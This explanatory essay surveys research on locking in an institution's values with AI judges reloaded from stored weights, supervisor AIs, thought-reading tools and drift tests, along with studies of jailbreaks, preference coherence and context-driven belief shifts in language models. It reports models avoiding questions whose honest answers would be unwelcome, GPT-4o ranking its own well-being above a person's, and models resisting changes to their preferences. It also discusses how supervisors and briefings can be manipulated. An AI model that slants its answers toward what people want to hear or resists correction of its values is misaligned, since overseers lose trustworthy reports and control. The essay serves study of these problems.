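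Finnveden largely agreed. If an AGI could learn and improve itself without risking its values as long as nobody modified its "values-file", then storing that file with enough redundancy would preserve its goals, and most of the precautions against drift would be unnecessary. He said he had mostly been imagining the harder case, in which goals are spread through the system's habits of thought, as they seem to be in humans, rather than stored separately.

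Today's language models are closer to the harder case. A model uses the same weights to recall what an election is and to decide whether to postpone one. Freezing all the weights stops the model's stored knowledge from changing, but anything it learns afterward has to come through its context, where it mixes with everything else the model uses to reach a decision.

Even a separate values file might not be enough to preserve a goal, because the concepts in the goal must also stay fixed. Suppose the file contains a formula that adds one point for every citizen who votes. The formula can stay identical while the rest of the system, which has to recognize citizens, keeps learning. If the system starts to count digital people as citizens, or stops counting people who have moved to another planet, the same formula will lead it to recommend different policies.

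### Resets, supervisors and tests

For the harder case, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from the principle that an institution should give less power to systems that have been acting and learning for a long time, and more to systems that have hardly changed. A system that never learns cannot do its job in a changing world, so the institution cannot simply reset every system every day and has to treat systems differently depending on the work they do.

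An AI that answers routine questions doesn't need years of experience, so the institution can frequently reset it to a thoroughly tested state. This gives the AI little time to stray, and engineers only have to test how it responds to short inputs.

An AI that manages a power grid or a research program may need to build up knowledge for years. Other AIs with less exposure to the same material supervise it. They may not understand the work well enough to judge every action, but they can block anything that looks catastrophic, especially if they have tools for reading the AI's thoughts. The institution also keeps retesting the AI's motives, and it can run several very similar systems on the same task in case one drifts by chance.

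When a field of research requires new knowledge, the institution experiments to find the smallest change to a trusted AI that will provide that knowledge, then tests the altered AI before using it.

When nobody is sure how the founding rules apply, or when the stakes are high, the institution loads an AI judge from its original stored weights. This judge has learned nothing since its creation, so it cannot have drifted. It receives only the information it needs to decide the case.

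When the founders' goals are complex, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tentatively prefer that supervisors check whether each system intends to do what the central judges want, rather than whether its goals match the founders' goals. Comparing goals would require every supervisor to understand a complicated constitution. With the simpler test, the institution could devote substantial resources to getting the interpretation right in one place. A loyal system that met an unfamiliar problem would ask for a ruling, and everyone would follow the same one. If each part of the institution interpreted the constitution for itself, the parts might slowly come to disagree and even fight.

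A single central interpreter, if corrupted, could mislead the whole institution. One proposed safeguard is to use several interpreters that settle their differences before issuing a ruling. Distant colonies would also need their own judges, since a colony 1,000 light-years away would have to wait 2,000 years for an answer.

Resetting and testing human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that AI systems might also deserve moral consideration. They describe the methods anyway, partly because unscrupulous rulers might use them.

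### Three signs of value drift

A judge that has just read about a thousand years of history will know things its stored original does not, and may reach conclusions that would have surprised the founders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that whether this counts as drift depends on the goal, but they propose three signs that should make the institution suspicious and a way to check for each.

- **The judge contradicts a clear principle.** The original stated its values so plainly that any sensible listener would see the conflict. If the constitution forbids hereditary rule and the judge wants to crown a king, nobody needs a subtle test. Copies that have read less than the judge should be able to catch it.
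- **A less-informed copy rejects what the judge wants.** After hearing a short but faithful summary, the copy is confident that the judge has broken a rule it never wanted broken. To look for such cases, the institution can have less-informed copies supervise the judge and question it about its reasoning. It can also assign limited AIs to search for accurate summaries that would make a copy object.
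- **The ruling depends on something that should not matter.** Judges who read the same arguments in a different order reach different conclusions, although they themselves agree that the order is irrelevant. To check for this in important cases, the institution starts many copies of the original and gives each one a different summary, with the evidence arranged differently. The copies can then compare their views, and can advise on how to brief further copies.

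The test that relies on summaries is easy to set off by mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a summary can make a good decision sound terrible by leaving out a crucial fact. Most operations, for example, could be truthfully summarized as "The doctor cut the patient open with a knife." They therefore say that the institution would need either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for concluding that the better-informed judge is wrong.

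### One woman or 400 voters

Suppose the founders write a constitution that gives every adult one vote. They train a judge to enforce it, then freeze and store the judge's weights, all before anyone has copied a human mind.

A thousand years later, a digital woman called Ines has copied herself until there are 400 of her. They have lived apart for thirty years, with different jobs, friends and political opinions, and all of them apply to vote. The AI that runs the electoral office has learned a great deal over the centuries, and its supervisors are satisfied that it is not trying to rig anything. But neither the office nor the supervisors can say whether the founders would have counted the women as 400 adults or one, so the office asks for a ruling.

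The institution loads the judge from storage. The judge understands voting but knows nothing about how people live after being copied, so it can't decide the case without a briefing. This briefing is a weak point, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede. A fresh judge has avoided all unnecessary information, but the information it needs may still change its values or expose an ambiguity in them.

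To check, the institution starts 100 judges. Fifty read a report about the separate lives of the 400 women, then one about the danger that a rich man could make a million copies of himself just before an election. The other fifty read the same reports in the opposite order. Of the 50 that read about the women's lives first, 45 vote to register all 400 women, compared with only 10 in the other group.

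All 100 judges have the same weights and have read the same words. They agree that the order should not matter, but it evidently did. If the institution added up the votes, the women would win with 55 out of 100. But if it had given 40 judges the women's lives first and 60 the danger first, and the judges had responded at the same rates, the total would have been 48 and the women would have lost. A majority vote can cancel out chance differences between judges who read the material in the same order, but here the result depends on how many judges get each order.

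The judges discuss the case and write a new briefing for another hundred copies, which also split. The institution then consults a less-informed copy. The copy is sure that the judges who favor registration have broken the constitution if the institution says they want to give one woman 400 votes, but sees nothing wrong if it says they want to give 400 adults one vote each. Both summaries are short, and each side would call its own faithful.

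It is hard to say that any of these judges has drifted. The founders never decided whether a copied person is a new person, so the judge they trained may have no settled view for the briefing to change. If so, reloading the judge produces a new answer, partly shaped by whoever writes the briefing, rather than recovering the founders' answer. A faction that wanted to change the constitution might then find it easier to influence the briefings than to tamper with the weights.

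### When the judges cannot agree

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that the institution could usually find out why its AIs disagreed and modify them to act as desired. But in Ines's case, someone would first have to decide what the desired answer was, and the modified judge would no longer be the one the founders stored. For problems that are hard to fix, they describe several fallbacks, each giving up more than the last.

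The institution can choose an option that certainly avoids disaster, even if it isn't the best, such as letting the 400 women share a single vote. The constitution would survive, but if the women really are 400 people, they would be 399 votes short at every election.

The institution can also keep its judges from seeing the arguments that led them to disagree. Engineers could build a weak AI to recognize arguments about copied minds and remove them from future briefings. The judges would stop disagreeing, but the institution would have blocked the evidence that might show its policy to be unjust.

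A more cautious institution could stop investigating philosophical questions it does not need to answer and, if it had enough power, prevent everyone else from investigating them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that even an incoherent set of values might last this way, because nobody would be allowed to think hard enough to discover the incoherence.

Finally, the institution could halt technological progress and social change. According to the paper, new technology alone probably wouldn't often shift an AI's values, but an institution that never wanted to face an unforeseen dilemma might still prefer to stop it. Had the founders banned the copying of minds, Ines's case would never have come up. AI systems in such a world would have little new to learn, so little would cause them to drift. But depending on when progress stopped, people might never be able to leave Earth, which the aging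 sun will make uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years.

A different problem for the theory, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, is that institutions that keep thinking might all eventually converge on similar behavior, for instance if there are moral truths to discover. In that case, societies that took philosophy seriously could not stabilize many different sets of values. Only institutions that refused to pursue certain questions could keep their differences, and the three writers hope that such institutions would be uncommon.

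### Confidence and cost

Given these options, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and therefore some technological progress, and would bring the risk of meeting aliens or some unknown physical event. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They consider the support for a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

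Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, questioned whether even the extreme precautions would work. In a 2022 comment on the work that Forethought later published, he imagined a civilization that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that the civilization's AIs share. If the judge has the flaw too, a thousand fresh copies could read the argument in a thousand different orders and all endorse it. Nothing would look like drift, because the copies would agree with one another and sincerely believe they were serving the original goal.

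Dai did not see how anyone could design a filter that reliably caught every such argument. Finnveden answered that an institution could do it "by being unreasonably conservative", with most AIs sticking narrowly to their jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. He broadly agreed with Dai that a civilization that wants to keep thinking about its values has no guarantee of thinking correctly, though he guessed that a competent and open-minded one would probably succeed in the end.

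Dai also thought that how much lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was technically feasible. If the only workable method destroys 99% of the future's potential value, he argued, that is more important to know than that the method exists. He then wondered whether this was unfair, since he already believed lock-in was feasible for anyone willing to accept extreme losses, and others might not believe that.

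He also doubted that an institution could stop philosophy while letting technology advance, because people often have to answer philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. The engineers who first copied Ines may have thought their work was purely technical, but it left the electoral office unable to count the voters.

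## Whether the weights hold one set of values: jailbreaks and preference tests

Reloading a judge from storage preserves its values only if the stored weights contain values. Some AI safety writers argue informally that the weights of today's language models don't, at least not in a sense we could rely on. Their argument starts from jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse.

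### The argument from jailbreaks

The argument concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the value-loading problem in 2014: how to give an artificial agent a value so that it pursues that value as a final goal. In 2025 JD Pressman, who writes about language models, claimed that researchers had basically solved it. The reply runs:

1. Some text can switch any language model into unaligned behavior, with no change to its weights.
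2. A system that text can switch in this way has not internalized its values.
3. So language models have not internalized their values.
4. Solving the value-loading problem requires internalized values.
5. So nobody has solved it for language models.

People who accept this argument can still agree that models understand human values fairly well and favor them by default, but they deny that this default is enough.

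Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably too strong, and said he should have written that models generalize human values, not that they internalize them. He argued that researchers now have a usable model of human values inside a machine, which until recently nobody knew how to build even in principle. You can predict how someone with very different values would judge a new case without sharing those values. Similarly, an agent could use a language model's picture of human values to choose its actions, even if some prompt would make the language model depart from it.

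Pressman also compared a bare language model to a person's subconscious, which would presumably produce nasty things too if someone could prompt it directly. Other parts of a person hold these impulses back. In an AI agent, a planner could track what should be happening and detect requests that don't fit, while another mechanism blocks unacceptable outputs as they appear. Commercial products already surround their main model with filters and monitors, but people have jailbroken those whole systems too. Pressman expects jailbreaks to become rare once developers really need them to.

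If he is right about where the resistance comes from, an institution that wants lasting values has to preserve the planner and the filters along with the main model. They are also files, so preserving them isn't much extra work.

### Possible contexts and actual ones

The second premise sets a very high standard. Drugs or torture could make almost anyone betray a friend, but we don't usually conclude that people never valued their friends. The argument and the lock-in proposals also make claims about different sets of contexts:

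- **Jailbreaks:** among all possible contexts, there is at least one in which the model is likely to violate its values.
- **Lock-in:** in the contexts that the system will actually receive, violations are rare enough, or mild enough, for the institution to survive them.

Both can be true if the model never receives the dangerous contexts, which depends on who supplies its input. A public chatbot receives text from millions of people, some of whom are looking for the worst possible input. A judge in storage reads only what the institution gives it. But frozen weights would help a faction trying to influence the judge's briefings, because a text that worked a century ago would still work. An institution that freezes the weights gives up the ability to retrain the model, which developers today can do in response to a new jailbreak.

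A long enough future also makes rare accidents likely. Suppose the judge hears ten cases a year, and one case in a million includes material that switches its behavior. Over a million years it will go wrong about ten times, and the chance that it never does is about 0.005%. The regime could survive these bad rulings if freshly loaded judges can overturn them, but a single ruling could end it by ordering the institution to replace the stored weights. Extra copies give little protection because they all share the same weakness.

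Jailbreaks therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every input, but the lock-in argument needs only an estimate of how often harmful contexts will arise and how much damage they will do.

### Values of a run

The jailbreak argument assumes that weights can have values. Values might instead belong to a run, meaning one continuous use of a model, from the opening instructions through everything the model then reads and writes.

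This view comes out of a dispute over whether more capable AI systems must also be more coherent, in the sense of always acting for the same purposes. Doubters say that training produces many separate habits, each triggered only in some contexts. One reply is that even if a mind can work without coherence, some tasks require it, because anything that completes a complicated project over several months has to direct thousands of actions toward one result. But that is a reason to expect coherence within the run that does the project, not across every run of the same weights. If a court used the same weights for the prosecution and the defense, each run might pursue its side single-mindedly for a year, even though the weights favored neither side.

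Some evidence supports a position in between. Some researchers who worked with the reasoning models of early 2025 thought each model had recognizable tendencies across many runs, such as a drive to finish tasks. Such a tendency is a property of the weights combined with a broad type of context.

If each run of a model has its own values, the founders would have to store the judge's opening instructions with its weights. Error correction protects both equally well. But what the judge reads afterward could also change its values, so the plan works best for short runs, in which the founders wrote most of the context. A judge that decides one case and is then shut down fits this description better than an AI that manages a power grid for decades.

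### Utilities that depend on context

A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and an agent with one tries to bring about states with higher numbers. People who argue that a superintelligent AI would be catastrophic often assume a single fixed function, U(s), where s is the state. Some critics propose U(s, c) instead, where the value of a state also depends on the context c. An agent like this might gather money for a project in one context and abandon the project in another, which makes its long-term behavior much harder to predict.

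They argue partly by counting. Suppose an agent can only rate states good or bad, and there are three states and four contexts. There are 2³ = 8 ways to rate the states while ignoring context, but 2¹² = 4,096 ways if context may matter, so only one in 512 of those ways ignores it. With realistic numbers of states and contexts, the share is practically zero.

But training does not pick functions at random. By the same kind of count, nearly every possible network produces gibberish, yet trained models write grammatical sentences in almost any context. The critics reply that training for good performance would not make values consistent across contexts, because an agent can do every training task perfectly and still want something else in situations that training never covered. This is possible, but we can't learn how often it happens by counting possible functions.

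Context can also change a choice without changing the utility function. For example, a judge might postpone an election after learning of a flood. An experiment testing whether utility itself depends on context, as in U(s, c), therefore has to keep the facts and options the same while changing the rest of the context.

### Rankings of 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence that models have coherent values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

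To test for coherence, they tried to explain all of a model's choices with one set of utilities. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The preferences count as coherent to the extent that the fitted numbers predict choices that were not used to fit them.

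The predictions improved with model size. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had reversed. Founders who want a judge's values to last might welcome that, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show that today's models actively resist changes to their values.

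They also checked whether the rankings depended on how they asked. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages, and when the questions contained typing errors, labelled the options differently, or followed long software-engineering logs. The last check seems especially relevant to AI agents, whose contexts fill up with similar material.

GPT-4o's choices implied some disturbing values, including that one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives and that its own well-being matters more than a middle-class American's.

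### Changing the form of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large to study whether the results of cultural values tests reflect the model or the test.

In one experiment, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries in human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

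In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings had an effect of 0.770 on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy. Telling a model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

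Prompts changed the models' answers, but not reliably in the intended direction. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. This suggests that an institution may struggle to correct its judge with a better prompt, although a faction trying to mislead the judge would face the same difficulty.

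They also reexamined how GPT-4o values lives in 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when a four-point scale forced it to favor one in each pair, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested GPT-4o, so differences between models can't fully explain the different results. The studies also differed in how far apart the options were. Many of the 500 outcomes are so unequal that rewording is unlikely to reverse the choice, whereas two versions of a cover letter with the same content are nearly tied. The same model can therefore have strong preferences in the first case and very weak ones in the second.

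The studies also treat order effects differently. Some models always pick "A" when they have no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and interpret the split as indifference. The fitted utilities then predict other choices better, which supports that interpretation. Khan and colleagues count similar effects as instability. Their approach is more useful for assessing lock-in, because order can change a ruling, as it did in Ines's case.

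The exchange rates between lives are particularly fragile. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to each good, such as lives saved in one country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of units, and a and b are fitted constants. If two countries have the same a, the number of lives in one that equals a single life in the other is e^(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. Suppose the gap is 0.23 and a is 0.1. The exchange rate is then about ten to one. If a is 1, the same gap gives only 1.26 to one. With the variances from the earlier example, a gap of 0.23 means choosing the favored country's single life 59% of the time. A dramatic exchange rate can thus come from a slight preference, if the model's utility rises slowly with the number of lives.

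This does not prove that the ranking of countries is an artifact. Training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal whenever it can, while a bias still affects choices in which it cannot stay neutral, such as how to allocate ambulances. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny the preference if someone asks outright.

### Tests of newer models

The comparison of writing tasks by Trhlik and colleagues helps explain why the software logs had so little effect. A log is irrelevant to a choice between two outcomes, but the task of writing a news article or a video script is relevant and can change the model's choice. When the team repeated the utility test with 50 outcomes, the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a rate of ten to one in one context could become about 25 to one, or four to one, in another.

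They also had models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture. For each model, they made 60 comparisons between pairs of contexts, of which about three should look significant by chance. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, shifted significantly in 15 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable, in 33. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result seems to conflict with the finding that larger models are more coherent.

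A large model can be more consistent than a small one within each context and less consistent between contexts. Suppose a small model chooses X over Y 60% of the time in every context, while a large one chooses X 95% of the time in a news article and 10% of the time in a video script. The large model may simply be better at recognizing what each task calls for.

Most tests of coherence use a single context, including a stricter one in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). That test made 20 models, up to GPT 5.4, start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. On average, the effect was large enough that a model would choose an otherwise similar question about six times out of seven. This could matter when a model is used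 as a judge, since nobody had asked the models to avoid bad news.

Other 2026 results show how much depends on the test:

- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits one utility ranking to each of seven models within each of four subject areas, and predicts 94.4% of the remaining choices. But the preferences did not work as incentives, so a model may rank an outcome highly without working harder to get it.
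- *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies outcomes by degree and checks whether a model's preference rises step by step. Reasoning before answering mattered more than size: a small model scored 58.2% with reasoning, while two larger versions without it scored 54.1% and 41.3%.
- *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares different ways of asking six models for dollar values. No model's answers fit a single utility, and the disagreements sometimes reversed which offer it preferred.
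- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which uses investment choices, broadly supports treating models as agents with stable preferences.
- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some of 30 models changed their preference for long-term options by over 20 percentage points across scenarios, while others barely moved. Context sensitivity evidently differs a lot between models, so an institution could look for a judge with little of it.

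Averages can hide the more serious problem of a model using different rankings in different runs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a model's choices as a mixture of several rankings. Suppose a model serving as a judge ranks elections above order and order above wealth in 70% of runs, but ranks order first, wealth second and elections last in the other 30%. On average, its choices would look like one ranking with elections on top and some noise. An institution that checked only the average would approve the judge and miss the 30% of runs in which it puts elections last.

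### Errors over longer reasoning

A judge that thinks about a hard case for a long time might also become less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by sampling many answers to the same question and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the correct answer is 0, a model that always says 2 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that says 2 half the time and −2 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

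The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because on the same science question, answers that took longer than usual were more incoherent, though about as accurate on average. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in almost every sample.

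Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Critics think this goes too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning, and that the paper switches between the two. The measure is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. If bias² falls from 1 to 0.1 and variance from 1 to 0.4, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the experiments also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models. *the hot mess paper conflates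 three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Most of the tasks also had a correct answer, and guessing differently each time on a hard physics question, for example, doesn't show a change in values.

For lock-in, variance is the easier error to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Polling many copies of a judge would likewise remove most of the variance, but not the effect of the briefing. But an AI that runs a power grid has to act on one decision at a time, and it usually can't undo an action and try again.

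## Conversations and reading that change a model's stated beliefs

Several research teams have tried to measure how much a model's answers change after it reads a briefing or has a long conversation, while its weights stay fixed.

### Talking tasks and reading tasks

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again.

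In the talking tasks, two models from different developers discussed a question they disagreed on. Thirty of the questions were requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and another 30 were moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists use loudspeakers when a backlog has delayed their permit. In a debate, each model argued its own side. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with an assigned technique: facts, appeals to values, social norms, empathy, or the views of respected leaders.

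In the reading tasks, the model read and summarized up to 80,000 words of one text, without anyone trying to persuade it. Geng and colleagues chose seven texts they considered conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven they considered progressive, including John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. In a variant, the model researched the same texts on the web. Before and after each task, it took sides on 51 political issues, such as gun control and rent control.

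The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. In each pair, the first number refers to what the model said and the second to what it did when it had to act. The persuasion column covers arguments from facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
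| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of the questions after ten rounds of discussion, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political answers after reading. Web research had less effect on stated positions, probably because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries, so no long text entered the context. The shift grew as the model read more conservative text, from 5,000 tokens to 80,000, whereas progressive text produced a shift early or not at all. The models' first answers already leaned progressive, which left them less room to move in that direction.

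### What the percentages measure

The 54.7% is the share of GPT-5's either-or answers that switched sides. Geng and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which leading models disagree, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 gave up half of its moral views. It also doesn't measure how far a view moved. On a scale from 0 to 100, a move from 51 to 49 switches the answer, but a move from 95 to 55 does not. When Geng and colleagues used such a scale, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points toward the opposite side after a debate.

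Some answers would have changed anyway, since models pick their words partly at random. If a model gives its usual answer to every question 84% of the time and is asked each question twice, its two answers will differ in 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 ≈ 27% of cases. That matches Grok 4's result without any reading. Geng and colleagues report no such retest, and their significance tests compare the shifts with zero, even though random variation alone would produce shifts above zero.

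The results for individual texts suggest that randomness explains only part of the shift. Grok 4 changed 13.7% of its answers after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and 51.0% after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. Random variation should be about the same whichever book the model reads, so it probably accounts for no more than 14 of those 51 percentage points. On the 100-point scale, Scruton's book moved Grok 4 by an average of 54 points, while no progressive text moved it by much more than one point. GPT-5 changed only 2% of its answers after reading Rawls but 31.4% after *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy program.

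The 27.2% is the average over all 14 texts, although the paper's abstract attributes it to texts "from the opposing position." Grok 4's average was about 34% for the conservative texts and 20% for the progressive ones. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng's summary for a general audience, confusingly opens by saying that Grok 4 was "trained on" conservative philosophy. Grok 4 had the books in its context, and the article later makes clear that the drift required no change to the model's weights.

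### Whether actions moved too

To test actions, Geng and colleagues either asked the model what it would do or gave it software tools and a job. In one job, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant who had no documents. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classified the political position that the action reflected, counting a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. But a clerk who favors open borders might also deny someone without documents because the rules require it, so the actions in these tests are weak evidence of the model's beliefs.

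The models' actions changed too, though not always as much as their statements. After a debate, GPT-5's statements changed more than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more. Statements tended to change in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. Even where the percentages for statements and actions are similar, a model may have changed its statements on some questions and its actions on others.

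Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed in 23% to 33% of cases after each text, regardless of its politics, which looks more like random variation than influence. The influence is clearer in Grok 4, whose actions changed in 59% to 70% of cases after four of the conservative texts, compared with 10% to 23% after the progressive ones.

AIhub warns that a model can report the same position as before while making choices that imply a different one. An institution that wanted to know whether its AI judge had shifted would therefore have to check the judge's choices as well as ask about its position.

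### What changes inside the model

A model might change its answers while its internal representation of the facts stays the same, as a person does when humoring a friend. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a stable representation in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. The team gave Gemma yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, once with each answer filled in. They then fitted a formula, φ, that reads the representation of an answer and gives true answers high scores and false ones low scores. To summarize how well φ separates the two, they added up the differences over all the questions:

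margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 from the margin, because φ now gives the false answer a higher score than the true one.

A user announced that it was "opposite day", and two example questions followed with absurd answers. This was enough to reverse the margin, so that false answers to science questions scored higher than true ones. Because φ might only have reflected which answer the user wanted, the team fitted it again with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to distinguish true answers from false ones whichever the user wanted.

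They then gave Gemma two long conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it talks about chakras, supposed centers of spiritual energy, and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general facts held roughly steady, but the margin for questions about each conversation's own subject turned negative. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general facts, but from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, though the right answers to the consciousness questions are less obvious.

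The effect was somewhat weaker in a version of Gemma with 12 billion weights and nearly absent in one with 4 billion. This fits AIhub's report that more capable models often shift more, perhaps because they make better use of what they read.

### A new belief or a new role

Lampinen and colleagues think that Gemma was playing a role, and three of their results support this. Conversations that other models had written changed Gemma's representations about as much as one it took part in. When the team used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the representations flipped back and forth depending on whose turn it was, which probably wouldn't happen if the model had really changed its mind. Science-fiction stories, which Gemma could recognize as fiction, had much less effect than conversations in which it seemed to have spoken the lines itself.

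They suggest that similar changes may underlie the shifts that Geng and colleagues found, but leave open whether those shifts are changes of belief or only of role. They tested few conversations. They also measured the representations after the answer was in place, so they cannot say whether the representations cause the answers. Geng and colleagues likewise make no claim about inner beliefs.

One way to test whether a model was convinced or was playing a role is to end the debate and give it a related task. Suppose GPT-5 changes its mind in a debate about street artists, and the user then says the exercise is over and asks for help drafting the city's permit rules. If GPT-5 goes back to its first view, it was probably playing a debater who lost. If the new view shapes the draft, it is acting more like someone who was convinced. Geng and colleagues measured shifts only immediately after each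 task, and they list how long a shift lasts as a question for future work.

A model's output has the same effect whether the model believes what it says or is playing a character who does, but the right response depends on which is happening. Reminding the model of its proper role might be enough if a long context has cast it as a rebel against its governing principles. If the context has instead given it good reasons to change its view, the reminder would suppress a correct conclusion.

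These results also weaken one safeguard in the lock-in proposal, which is that supervisors use tools to read an AI's thoughts. A detector that engineers fitted on a freshly loaded AI judge could label false statements as true by the end of a long hearing, even though nobody had changed the weights or the detector.

### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift settled at a steady level over conversations of about eight to ten turns. If drift instead grew with every turn, a long enough conversation could move a model almost any distance from where it started.

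At each turn they compared a model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard for sticking to the goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

where q(y) is the model's probability for an output y and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. It is zero when the two agree completely. In the election example, if one model approves the suspension with probability 0.30 and the standard does so with probability 0.01, D is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.99), or about 0.78.

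In one task, small open models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone while a user asked for something chattier and then for a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. To describe how divergence moved from one turn to the next, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line:

change in D = a + bD

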